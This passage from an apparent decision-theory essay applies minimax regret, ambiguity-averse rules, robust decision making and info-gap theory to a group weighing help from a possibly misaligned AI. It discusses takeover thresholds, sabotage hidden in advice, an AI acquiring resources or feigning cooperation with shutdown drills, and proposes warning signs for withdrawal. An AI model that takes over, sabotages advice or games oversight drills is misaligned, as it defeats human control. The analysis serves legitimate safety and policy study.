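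The group might try to stay below the level of powers at which a takeover becomes possible. Suppose a misaligned AI does no harm below that level and takes over at or above it, while a faithful AI's help remains proportional to the powers it is given. If the level is 80% of the full powers, the group can stop just short of it with a largest regret of about 12. If the level is 30%, stopping just short gives up most of the benefit of a faithful AI, and the largest regret is about 42, slightly worse than accepting everything. When an AI can take over with less than a third of the powers, minimax regret makes the alarming recommendation to accept everything rather than any safe share. The group is also unlikely to know where the level is, and a misaligned AI would have a reason to make it seem higher than it is.

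The benefits may not be proportional to the powers granted either. Part of a missile defense might bring no benefit, so the group could still be defeated even if it gave 60% of the powers to a faithful AI.

An alliance of similar countries wouldn't necessarily solve the problem by having six out of ten accept, either. If they all used copies of the same AI, and it took control of the six, it would probably threaten the other four as well. In their work on tuberculosis, Manski and Rachel Cassidy assume that treating one patient doesn't affect the spread of the disease to others, but the corresponding assumption about AI takeovers would be hard to believe.

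The group could instead draw lots, with a 60% chance of accepting in full. The averages are again 76 and 16, and the largest regret, calculated from these averages, is again 24. But if the choice it draws turns out to be wrong, its actual regret is 40 if it accepted and 60 if it refused. Drawing lots limits the damage only on average, which is of little help to a country that can draw only once, while a health service that splits its patients limits the actual damage.

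### What energy planners found

Energy planners have long used minimax regret, which they call *least worst regret*. Public bodies like it partly because they can follow a fixed procedure without choosing probabilities, which makes it harder for firms to accuse them of favoritism.

National Grid, the company that ran Great Britain's electricity system, used minimax regret in 2015 to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for the winter of 2019–20. It weighed the risk of power cuts, which it valued at £17,000 for each megawatt-hour of unmet demand, against the cost of securing unneeded capacity, at £49,000 a year for each megawatt. The company considered 19 scenarios, made up of five major ones and 14 variations, such as an unusually cold winter.

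Zachary showed that only two of the 19 scenarios determined the answer, 47.8 gigawatts. Both were minor variations, one with very low demand for capacity and the other with very high demand. The other 17 could have changed a good deal without affecting the result, as long as none became more extreme than those two. Anderson and Zachary later proved more generally that when planners choose the sizes of *n* different investments, and the costs vary smoothly enough, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the choice.

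The answer was reasonable. A planner who considered only the two extreme scenarios would have reached it by giving the low one a probability of 0.68 and the high one 0.32. Equal probabilities would have led to 48.0 gigawatts across all 19 scenarios and 47.7 across the five major ones. Zachary says the answers agreed because, in this case, the scenarios were spread fairly evenly between the extremes and their costs followed similar curves. In 2021, a government-appointed panel of experts was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who avoid choosing probabilities largely replace that problem with the problem of choosing the extreme scenarios.

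The group faces a worse version of the same problem. With two options, its choice depends on only two columns of the table, the one where accepting beats refusing by the most and the one where refusing beats accepting by the most. Suppose a minister who opposes the deal adds a column in which the AI takes control and keeps people in permanent misery, so that accepting scores −1,000 and refusing still scores 40. The largest regret of accepting is now 1,040, so the group refuses.

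A colleague who favors the deal can reply with a column in which the AI is faithful and the rival intends a massacre, so that accepting scores 100 and refusing scores −1,000. The largest regret of refusing is then 1,100, and the group accepts again. Each minister has to argue only that her column is possible, not that it is likely. Dominitz and Manski warn that the choice can vary markedly with the states people list, so they want the list to be realistic. To decide which extremes are realistic enough to include, the ministers would need at least a rough judgment of how probable they are.

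## Ambiguity aversion and sets of probabilities

The ministers can also express their rough judgments about what is realistic as a range of probabilities and use that range directly in the decision. Economists and philosophers have developed several rules that use the whole range, many of them in response to a thought experiment about colored balls.

### Ellsberg's urns

The military analyst Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices in which many reasonable people deliberately violate Savage's axioms. In his best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and a player compares four bets on its color:

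| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reports that experiments confirm people typically prefer A to B and D to C. Either preference is reasonable alone, but no single assignment of probabilities fits both. A player who prefers A to B must think red more likely than black. If she also prefers D to C, she must think "black or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow", and therefore black more likely than red.

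These choices break the sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do C and D, so under it the player should ignore yellow in both comparisons. Without the yellow column, A is the same bet as C, and B is the same bet as D. Savage himself made choices of this kind when Ellsberg tested him, and stood by them.

The usual explanation is that people prefer bets with known odds. The chance of winning is known to be one third for bet A and two thirds for bet D. For B it could be anything from zero to two thirds, and for C anything from one third to one. Maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule can't explain the pattern, because all three would leave the player indifferent within each pair. Every bet pays $0 at worst and $100 at best, and the largest regret is the same for both bets in a pair.

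Ambiguity aversion is different from risk aversion. A risk-averse person might take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100. Suppose she can instead win $100 by drawing a red ball from one of two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. If she thinks red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn, both urns give her an even chance of $100, so risk aversion gives her no reason to prefer either. Most people still prefer the urn with known contents, whichever color wins.

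The scores in the base table already reflect the group's attitude to risk, because they are based on which gambles with known odds it would take over certain defeat. Ambiguity aversion is an additional dislike of unknown odds. On the two-option menu, an ambiguity-averse group might accept help from an AI with a known 50% chance of being misaligned but refuse it from one whose chance could be anything from 20% to 80%.

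### Ranking options by their lowest expected value

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that fits the usual choices. For each option, the group calculates the expected value at every probability it considers possible and keeps the lowest result. It then takes the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If *P* is the set of probabilities of misalignment, the group looks for

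max over *c* of min over *p* in *P* of [ (1 − *p*) × *w*(*c*, aligned) + *p* × *w*(*c*, misaligned) ]

For the urn, the lowest expected values are about $33 for A, $0 for B, $33 for C and $67 for D, so the player prefers A to B and D to C.

Suppose the group's probability interval runs from 5% to 65%. The expected values are then:

| | At 5% | At the midpoint, 35% | At 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 95 | 65 | 35 |
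| Limited help | 68.25 | 57.75 | 47.25 |
| Refuse | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A group that used the midpoint as its single probability would accept. A group that followed Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would take limited help, because that option has the highest value in the last column, 47.25. If it could only accept or refuse, it would refuse, because refusing has a value of 40 and accepting has a value of 35.

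The rule is the same as expected value when the interval is a single number, and the same as maximin when it runs from 0% to 100%. For intervals in between, Arrow's complaint that no amount of evidence can change a maximin choice doesn't apply, because years of faithful service by the AI could lower the upper end. The group would also accept help when misalignment is at most 5% likely, which it would not do under maximin.

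Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, derived their rule from axioms. Under the standard *independence* axiom, someone who prefers one option to another must still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportions, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option gives the same result in every state, because mixing in other options can hedge against uncertainty about the state. They add an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either one.

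The unknown urn with 100 balls shows why hedging can help. A bet on red might have no chance of winning, and so might a bet on black, but a player who tosses a fair coin to choose the color has an even chance whatever the urn contains. In the base table, the group gains nothing by mixing accepting with limited help, because both lose value as misalignment becomes more likely. Exposing the AI, which scored 20 if the AI was aligned and 90 if it was misaligned, gains value as misalignment becomes more likely. With the interval from 5% to 65%, the lowest expected value is 35 for accepting, 23.5 for exposing, and 50.25 for a coin toss between them.

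But once the coin lands, the group is left with one of two options that it ranks well below the toss itself, so it would want to toss again.

### Who sets the upper end

None of the three options in the base table does better with a misaligned AI than with an aligned one. The lowest expected value therefore always comes at the highest probability in the interval, and the upper end does all the work:

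| Upper end of the interval | Accept | Limited help | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55 | 54.25 | 40 | Accept |
| 65% | 35 | 47.25 | 40 | Limited help |
| 90% | 10 | 38.5 | 40 | Refuse |

Setting the lower end to 0% or 44% in every row would not change the results. In this table, the rule amounts to maximizing expected value using the most pessimistic probability that the group takes seriously. The choice switches at the same break-even probabilities as before, 46% and 86%.

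The group has to decide who sets that number. The company that built the AI has an interest in a low one, and a minister who opposes the deal has an interest in a high one. The minister only has to argue that the evidence doesn't rule out a 90% chance of misalignment, while the company has to show that it does. Placing the heavier burden on the company may be appropriate when the loss would be permanent, but the group should recognize that it is adopting a policy about whom to believe. It could ask people with no stake in the deal to set the range before anyone calculates which option that range favors.

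Even disinterested people would have to decide what counts as ruling a probability out. A statistician who moves from a 95% standard of confidence to a 99% standard gets a wider interval from the same data. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) object more generally that the set of probabilities in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule mixes what people believe with how much they dislike ambiguity. If one minister uses 5% to 65% and another uses 5% to 90%, the second may know less or may only be more cautious. If the set represents information alone, then everyone who uses the rule has the same extreme attitude to ambiguity and considers only the worst probability in the set.

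### Less extreme versions

Ellsberg thought that many people are less pessimistic than this and act as if bad outcomes were only somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. His rule takes a weighted average of an option's expected value under the best estimate and its lowest expected value. The more someone trusts the best estimate, the more weight it gets. If the group's best estimate is 35% and the group weights the two values equally, accepting scores 50, limited help 52.5 and refusing 40, so the group would choose limited help. It would accept if it gave the best estimate more than about 63% of the weight.

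The *alpha* version of the rule applies the Hurwicz rule to expected values. The group gives a weight of α to the highest expected value across the interval and 1 − α to the lowest. With the interval from 5% to 65%, accepting scores 35 + 60α, limited help scores 47.25 + 21α and refusing scores 40. The group accepts if α is above about 0.31 and takes limited help otherwise. The lower end of the interval now affects the decision too, but the group must choose how optimistic to be, as with Hurwicz's original rule.

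The *smooth* model of Klibanoff and colleagues separates belief from attitude. Suppose one adviser puts the probability of misalignment at 10%, another puts it at 70%, and the group gives each an equal chance of being right. It calculates every option's expected value under each adviser's probability. It then puts these values through a function φ that rises more and more slowly, so that a bad value drags the average down by more than an equally good one raises it. In symbols, an option's score is

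Σ μ(*p*) × φ( expected value at *p* )

where μ(*p*) is the weight the group gives to each probability. One standard choice, which represents a constant degree of ambiguity aversion, is φ(*u*) = −exp(−0.05*u*). Under it, accepting is worth φ(90) ≈ −0.011 if the first adviser is right and φ(30) ≈ −0.223 if the second is. The average is about −0.117, the same as φ(42.9). The group therefore regards accepting as no better than a certain 42.9, which is its *certainty equivalent*:

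| | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 70% | Average | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 90 | 30 | 60 | 42.9 |
| Limited help | 66.5 | 45.5 | 56 | 53.4 |
| Refuse | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

On the plain averages the group would accept, but with this φ it takes limited help, whose value depends much less on which adviser is right. A little aversion is enough to change the choice. If the aversion setting is 0.01 instead of 0.05, the group barely accepts, and at slightly higher settings it takes limited help. On the two-option menu it accepts until the setting reaches about 0.07. As the setting rises without limit, the model approaches Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

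The ministers can now argue separately about how far to trust each adviser and how cautious to be. But they need weights for the advisers, and those weights are themselves probabilities. With equal weights, the overall chance of misalignment is 40%. An ambiguity-neutral colleague could reasonably ask why the group doesn't use that figure and accept, since the chances of victory and of losing control are then the same as in a lottery with known odds. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that a guess of 20% about which expert is best informed is much weaker information than a known 20% chance in a lottery, and that people may want to be more careful with it. This explains why people treat the two differently, but a critic can still argue that they shouldn't.

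It is also unclear how the group would find its own φ. The original derivation uses preferences over bets on which probability is right. Nobody could settle such a bet here, because a single AI that turns on its users is consistent with both 10% and 70%. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) derive the same formula from preferences over ordinary options. They also study the special case in which the chooser believes data could reveal the true probability. That belief would make sense for a large population of similar AIs, but hardly for one AI facing one decision.

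### When the rival is the unknown

If the value of refusing is fixed at 40, ambiguity aversion can only count against accepting the AI's help. But the group may also know little about its rival. Suppose refusing could be worth anything from 20 to 60. It would be worth 20 if defeat were much more brutal than the group had assumed, and 60 if the group had a one-in-three chance of winning unaided and otherwise suffered ordinary defeat.

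Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, refusing now scores 20. If the chance of misalignment is still between 5% and 65%, accepting scores 35. When these are the only two options, the group therefore accepts the help it would have refused before, even though it has learned nothing reassuring about the AI and the midpoint for refusing is still 40.

On the full menu, limited help still wins if its scores don't change. But they probably would, because limited help often ends in defeat. If it brings an even chance of victory with a faithful AI and a one-in-eight chance of a takeover with a misaligned one, as in the earlier illustration, a score of 20 for defeat lowers its scores from 70 and 35 to 60 and 17.5. Its lowest expected value is then about 32.4, so accepting in full becomes the best option. (This depends on the base table's assumption that a faithful AI always brings victory. If the rival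 might win anyway, accepting would lose value too.)

An ambiguity-averse group marks down whichever option depends most on something it doesn't know, which may not be the option that involves AI. An official who wants the deal can therefore stress how little anyone knows about the rival, and an opponent can do the same with the AI.

The same thing happens in simple models of whether to spend money on reducing existential risk. For example, a donor might choose between helping people now, which is worth 1 for certain, and funding a project to prevent a coming catastrophe, which is worth 100 if it works and humanity survives, and 0 if it fails. A donor who considers only the lowest expected value, and can't rule out that the project is useless, helps people now.

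If instead the project would certainly work but the catastrophe may never come, funding prevention guarantees 100. Helping people now is worth 101 if there was no danger and 1 if there was, so the same donor funds prevention. The group's choice resembles the first case if it is sure that it needs help but unsure that the AI will be faithful, and the second if it is sure of the AI but unsure that it would lose without help.

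### Rules that allow no verdict

Some theorists think that a group with a wide interval should admit that it can't rank every pair of options. Under the *unanimity* rule, one option is at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high at every probability in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) attributes this rule to the economist Truman Bewley and the statistician Peter Walley.

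With an interval from 5% to 65%, the group can't rank accepting against refusing, because the break-even probability of 60% lies inside the interval. It can't rank accepting against limited help either, because their break-even probability is 46%. But limited help beats refusing at every probability up to 86%, so the group can rule out refusing. This result seems useful, because anyone who accepts the interval and the scores must agree with it.

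The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test, which permits an option only if it is the best one at some probability in the set. For the base table and this interval, Levi's test and the unanimity rule permit the same options. They differ for the weaker form of limited help that scored 65 with an aligned AI and 10 with a misaligned one. If the interval runs from 5% to 90%, neither accepting nor refusing beats that option at every probability, so the unanimity rule permits it. Levi's test excludes it because it is not the best option at any of those probabilities.

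The group still has to choose when more than one option survives. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* adds an *inertia* assumption, under which people keep the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. If the status quo is to use no AI, a group with the interval from 5% to 65% refuses on the two-option menu and accepts limited help on the full menu. With this status quo, inertia always leads to the same choice as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule on the two-option menu. Refusing is worth 40 at every probability, so the lowest expected value of accepting is above 40 only if accepting is better throughout the interval.

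The match disappears if the AI already has full powers. Neither refusing nor limited help beats accepting at every probability from 5% to 65%, so a group that treats the existing arrangement as its status quo leaves the AI in charge. Two governments with the same evidence and values would then do opposite things because one had installed the AI earlier. It also isn't obvious what the status quo is for a country that is losing, since doing nothing won't preserve its present position.

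Gilboa and colleagues compare such defaults to acquittal in a criminal court, which follows when guilt can't be established beyond a reasonable doubt. A civil court has no such default and must decide for one side, even on weaker evidence. They relate the unanimity rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule in a similar way, using the same set of probabilities for both. A choice is *objectively rational* if the chooser can convince others that it is right, which requires unanimity across the set. It is *subjectively rational* if others can't convince her that it is wrong, and for this she compares the options' lowest expected values. A minister could use both rules by first showing her colleagues that limited help beats refusing. If she then prefers limited help to accepting, they can disagree but can't prove her mistaken.

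Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, tested whether suspending judgment helps a bettor. Computer players bet on a coin of unknown bias for 1,000 games. They observed four new tosses before each bet, and the stakes varied randomly. A player could abstain and receive nothing. One player started from equal probabilities for heads and tails, updated on the tosses and maximized its expected winnings. Nine others used sets of probabilities with various decision rules.

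The player with a single probability had the best average winnings across five coins, with chances of heads from 10% to 90%. Some others matched it on the less biased coins, but none beat it. It was also best at avoiding an overall loss. Players who abstained passed up bets they could have won, so they had no earlier winnings to offset their losses.

The result counts against treating abstention as the cautious option, but it depends on the coin continuing to provide useful evidence, and the group has no long series of similar AIs to learn from. On the other hand, the group will be defeated if it abstains, whereas the players lost nothing directly by abstaining.

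### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Most people prefer known odds, but that doesn't show that they should. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that anyone who accepts the usual urn choices as rational must also accept behavior that most economists would call absurd, such as letting sunk costs affect decisions or avoiding information.

In the three-color urn, a player's choice can depend on a prize she can no longer win, much as it might depend on a sunk cost. Suppose she learns that the ball is not yellow, and only then chooses between red and black. If she sticks to the usual preferences, she bets on red if yellow would have paid nothing and on black if yellow would have paid $100. If she ignores the yellow prize, then in at least one of these cases she has to abandon the plan she preferred before she heard the news.

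In defense of ambiguity aversion, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that someone without information can only choose a probability arbitrarily, and that it is more rational to admit this than to pretend to know. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) grant in *Rejoinder* that the standard Bayesian approach doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

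The two sides partly answer different questions. The critics show that ambiguity-averse people can be inconsistent over a series of choices, and the defenders show that people can choose consistently and still be wrong each time. For a group that makes one final decision, relying on a bad probability is a greater danger than inconsistency. The critics' objection becomes more serious if the group hands over power in stages.

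A third position is that people should respond to ambiguity without trying to avoid it. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that existing theories fail to show that the urn choices are rational, but argues that a rational person aims for *robustness*. Which choice is robust depends on the available options, so Nehring thinks such a person may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Manski's defense of minimax regret relies on a similar idea, that changing the available options can reasonably change the choice.

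In *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, Galeazzi and Rich (2025) set aside consistency and ask which rules produce better results. They simulated populations of agents that faced hundreds of randomly generated decision problems, each with a set of probabilities. Some agents used Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, some used forms of minimax regret, and some drew one probability distribution from the set and maximized expected value. After every 50 rounds, new agents replaced the worst-performing tenth, and rules that had earned more were more likely to spread.

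When agents made decisions alone, expected-value maximizers usually took over if there were five or seven options. With three options, agents that minimized *distribution-regret* usually won. Distribution-regret is the largest gap, across all the probabilities in the set, between an option's expected value and the best available expected value. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule did poorly in both cases.

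It did much better in coordination games, where agents gain by choosing the same action as their partners, and either it or distribution-regret always took over. Expected-value maximizers rarely survived even when Galeazzi and Rich gave them identical beliefs, because they often coordinated on a worse outcome. For example, two people who each expect to find the other in the bathroom will meet there, although both would rather meet at the bar.

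These results could matter to allies who need to adopt the same policy on AI, but the group in the base table is closer to an agent deciding alone. With the table's three options and an interval from 5% to 65%, the largest distribution-regrets are 12.25 for accepting, 26.75 for limited help and 55 for refusing. The rule that did best in small problems of this kind therefore favors accepting in full, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule favors limited help. However, the simulation is a poor guide to a choice that could end in permanent loss of control, because it rewarded agents for their total earnings over many rounds, which limited the damage from one very bad result.

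## Robust decision making and satisficing

The rules so far all select a row from a finished table. *Robust decision making* (RDM) is a method for questioning the table itself. Analysts test each option under a great many sets of assumptions, find where it fails and try to improve it. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the method around 2000. It grew out of arguments there in the 1980s over whether combat simulations were useful if nobody trusted their predictions.

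### Running the analysis backward

Analysts usually predict the future first and then recommend the best response to it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe RDM as running this analysis backward, starting with a plan and looking for the futures in which it would fail. The work goes in a cycle:

1. The people making the decision list their goals, their possible strategies and the facts they are unsure of.
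2. Analysts build a computer model that works out what a strategy would achieve under a given set of assumptions. They run it for each strategy under hundreds or thousands of different sets.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate a strategy's failures from its successes.
4. Everyone compares what each strategy gains and gives up, revises the strategies to deal with the failures, and goes through the cycle again.

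Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with David Robalino and Robert Lempert's 2000 study of climate policy, which compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. In the model, a varied population of simulated energy users chose technologies. Their choices affected the economy and later policy, which then affected their next choices.

Robalino and Lempert had single estimates for some of the model's parameters, such as the amount of carbon in the air before industrialization, but only plausible ranges for others. There were far too many possible combinations to run, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 representative ones. They then identified the five parameters that mattered most to the decision, varied those and held the others at their averages. They scored each policy by its regret in each future.

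The combination could do better than the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and either the new technologies became much cheaper as more people adopted them or people learned a lot about the technologies by using them. Robalino and Lempert also mapped the results against the probability that climate change would do great damage and the probability that the economy would depart from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combination was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or high. In the last step of RDM, analysts search the futures they left out for counterexamples and revise the strategies if they find any.

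This finding shows what someone would have to believe to prefer one policy to another, but not which policy to adopt. The break-even probability shows the same thing on a very small scale, with three strategies and one uncertain parameter. In a 2006 paper that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, Lempert and three colleagues wrote that "RDM does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs for people to consider.

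The same paper acknowledged that only experience could show whether RDM leads to better decisions. Little such experience exists so far, because the policies in question take decades to play out. The existing studies cover how people use the tools and what they think of them.

### How good is good enough?

Although RDM doesn't pick a strategy, its developers do recommend a way of picking one. Under *robust satisficing*, the group decides what result would be good enough and takes the option that stays good enough over the widest range of plausible assumptions. ("Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling for a satisfactory option instead of looking for the best.)

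The range can consist of possible futures or of possible probabilities. With only two futures, the first version is too crude to be much help. If 45 is good enough, for instance, accepting and limited help each pass in one column of the base table and fail in the other. The second version gives clearer answers. For each option, the group works out how likely misalignment could be before the option's expected value fell below the threshold:

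| Threshold | Accept | Limited help | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | up to 62% | up to 91% | any probability | Refuse |
| 45 | up to 55% | up to 71% | none | Limited help |
| 60 | up to 40% | up to 29% | none | Accept |

The group's choice depends almost entirely on the threshold. The group refuses help at thresholds up to 40, the score for defeat, chooses limited help between 40 and about 54, and accepts above that. If it can only refuse or accept, it refuses at a threshold of 40 and accepts at 41.

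A group facing defeat may well set its threshold above 40, since most governments would probably not consider defeat good enough. Refusing help then falls short at every probability of misalignment, and raising the threshold pushes the group toward riskier choices. A gambler who must repay a debt by morning might reasonably stake everything on one bet, because any smaller sum is useless to him. But the group scores defeat 40 points above losing control, and a threshold of 60 makes it treat expected values of 40 and 0 as the same failure.

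The score for losing control still affects the choice through the expected values. If it were −1,000 instead of 0, accepting would meet the threshold of 60 only if the probability of misalignment were below 4%. Limited help would meet the threshold at probabilities up to 29%, provided its score of 35 reflects only bad advice, and the group would choose limited help instead.

The answer can also change if the group has evidence about the AI. The table above counts every probability from 0% to 100%. If the evidence narrows that range to 5% to 65% and the threshold is 38, limited help and refusing are both good enough throughout the range. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a test that options must pass, and using other grounds to choose among those that do. The group could then take limited help, which has a higher expected value than refusing at every probability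 in the range.

### Does counting futures bring probability back?

Mogensen and Thorstad think robustness is appealing because people worry about relying on best guesses. A group that acts on a best guess of 35% would accept the AI's help on the two-option menu, even if the group's evidence were equally consistent with 65%, at which accepting is worse than defeat. They have a similar complaint about rules such as Gilboa and Schmeidler's, under which one or two extreme probabilities can determine the choice, however many moderate ones favor a different option.

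But to say that an option does well on *more* of the probabilities, the group needs a way to measure them. The table above measures them by length, so the stretch from 10% to 20% counts for as much as the stretch from 80% to 90%. This looks a lot like assigning a probability to each probability. Savage objected that such weights always average out to a single probability, as they did in the smooth model. Here that probability is 50%, and the group might as well maximize expected value with it. Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues, who proposed an early robustness criterion in 1972, noted that it matched the principle of insufficient reason, with every acceptable result scored as 1 and every other result as 0.

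The problem doesn't affect the three options in the base table. Each of their ranges either starts at 0% or is empty, so a range that reaches 71% contains one that reaches 55% and is at least as large by any measure. The problem does affect options like exposing the AI, which scored 20 if the AI was aligned and 90 if it was misaligned. With a threshold of 45, exposing is good enough whenever misalignment is more than about 36% likely, a range of 64 points, while accepting has a range of 55. If the group counts only probabilities from 5% to 65%, accepting has the larger range, with 50 points to exposing's 29. The evidence may justify the narrower interval, but the group still has to decide how to weight the probabilities inside it.

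Mogensen and Thorstad reply on behalf of robust satisficing that weights on a set of possibilities are probabilities only if exactly one of the possibilities is true. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is poor, no single probability is correct, and the right response is to hold a whole set of probabilities. On that view, a measure of how much of the set favors an option isn't a probability.

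They aren't sure how persuasive this is. People who work on deep uncertainty often describe the probabilities as *unknown*, which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails when the group counts futures instead of probabilities, as RDM analysts usually do, because exactly one future will come true, and the AI either would betray the group or wouldn't. If it betrays the group in 700 of 1,000 simulated futures, an analyst who treats all the futures alike has in effect set the chance of misalignment at 70%.

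### Why settle for good enough?

Someone who cares about robustness can use the *domain criterion*, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, and choose the option that is best, rather than just satisfactory, over the widest range of probabilities. In the base table, accepting is best over 46 percentage points, limited help over 40 and refusing over 14, so the group accepts. The criterion doesn't need a threshold, which looks like a considerable advantage.

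Simon's reasons for satisficing don't apply here. He was describing people who look at options one at a time and stop at the first acceptable one because searching takes effort, whereas the group has all its options in front of it.

Mogensen and Thorstad draw a better reason from voting theory. In this analogy, each probability of misalignment is a voter. Under Starr's criterion, every voter names one favorite and the option with the most votes wins, as in most national elections. Robust satisficing is like *approval voting*, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. A well-known fault of the first system is that similar candidates split the vote.

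Suppose someone proposes accepting all of the AI's help except with nuclear weapons, which scores 95 if the AI is aligned and 12 if it is misaligned. This option is best when the probability of misalignment is between about 29% and 52%. Full help is now best over only 29 percentage points, while limited help is still best over 34, so the group chooses limited help. It has switched from full to limited help because it learned of another option that accepts nearly all of the AI's help.

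With a fixed threshold this can't happen, because whether one option is good enough doesn't depend on what else is available. At a threshold of 60, the new option is good enough up to 42%, slightly higher than the limit for accepting in full, so the group chooses it. At a threshold of 45, the group chooses limited help whether or not the new option is available. This matters a good deal in practice because officials can always divide a policy into several versions.

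RDM analysts usually define "good enough" as having low regret, which reintroduces the problem because regret depends on the other options. In 2003, Lempert and two colleagues defended regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish later beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding split votes is more important. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If the planet became uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even after learning that nothing could have prevented it. Similarly, if an AI were going to take control whatever the group did, every option would have almost no regret.

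Their argument supports fixed thresholds over Starr's criterion, but the group still has to choose the threshold, and the base table shows how much depends on that choice. They also concede that other voting methods, including some that need no threshold, might beat both. They consider this possibility the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

### How wrong the best estimate could be

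*Info-gap decision theory*, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed, is a closely related method that starts from a best estimate. According to *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011), an analyst needs a model of the system, a description of the uncertainty and a performance goal. She then finds the largest error in the estimate at which each option still meets the goal. If the group's best estimate of misalignment is 35% and it requires at least 45, accepting meets the goal with an error of up to 20 percentage points and limited help with an error of up to 36, while refusing misses it even if the estimate is right. The group therefore takes limited help, as it did under robust satisficing. The analyst can also consider favorable errors, using what *Application of information gap decision theory in practical energy problems* (2019) calls the *opportunity function*.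 Accepting would be worth 80 if the estimate were 15 points too high, and limited help could never be worth that much.

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) proves that, under mild conditions, the info-gap choice has the best worst-case expected value for a certain size of error. In the base table, requiring 45 gives the same choice as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with an upper end of 71%, and requiring 60 gives the same choice as that rule with an upper end of 40%. A group that demands a better result therefore chooses as though it trusted the AI more.

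### Putting the offer through the full method

A full RDM study of the offer would include many things that the base table holds fixed. Besides the chance of misalignment, the analysts would vary:

- how much power a misaligned AI would need before it could take over
- how often reviewers would miss sabotage in its advice
- how likely the group is to lose without help, and how harsh defeat would be
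- how likely even a faithful AI is to bring victory
- whether the rival is about to get a dangerous AI of its own

One of RAND's cases shows why it matters which assumptions stay fixed. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a law under which the government shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND ran a model of the law's cost with thousands of combinations of 17 parameters. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners after such an attack. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed Congress would pay these owners nothing and concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money. At almost any other level of compensation, the law would have saved taxpayers money.

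The assumption that refusing means certain defeat may have a similar effect here. With a threshold of 45, refusing is not good enough if defeat is certain, because its value is only 40. But if the group has at least a one-in-twelve chance of winning alone, that value rises to 45 or more, which is good enough at every probability of misalignment. Ministers who disagree completely about the AI might still be able to agree on whether the group has that chance.

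The same example shows that counting futures can mislead, because the result depends on which futures the analysts include. If they spread the futures for the two-option menu evenly over every chance of misalignment and defeat, refusing is good enough in 92% of them and accepting in 55%. If they decide that a chance of defeat below 90% isn't plausible, refusing is good enough in only 17%, and accepting still in 55%. A map of where each option fails would be more useful to the ministers than either count, because it would show them that the dispute is about how likely the rival is to defeat them.

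The model would be least reliable on AI takeover, the outcome that matters most. Analysts can use records of past wars to simulate a rival, but they have no records of AIs taking over countries, and an AI smarter than they are might find a route to power that isn't in any of their runs. The group should also keep the suspect AI out of the modeling, however good it is at modeling.

### Warning signs and withdrawal

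After finding where a plan fails, RDM analysts often make it adaptive by choosing signs to watch for and deciding in advance what to do if they appear. Lempert and colleagues describe how this helped a water agency in southern California. Its 25-year plan became too expensive in about 120 of 200 simulated futures, mostly ones in which rain decreased, less of it reached the underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Keeping the same early steps but adding a check every five years, with corrections if supply was falling behind, reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with more recycling and storage, which failed in 25.

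The group could likewise accept the AI's help on terms that tell it when to withdraw. Suitable signs might include:

- reviewers find deliberate flaws in the AI's work
- the AI acquires passwords, money or computing power that its tasks don't require
- a drill shows that operators can no longer shut it down within an agreed time
- the rival sues for peace, so the group no longer needs the help

The drill may be the most valuable of these, because the AI doesn't have to reveal its intentions for the sign to appear. (An AI that recognized the drill could still cooperate with it.)

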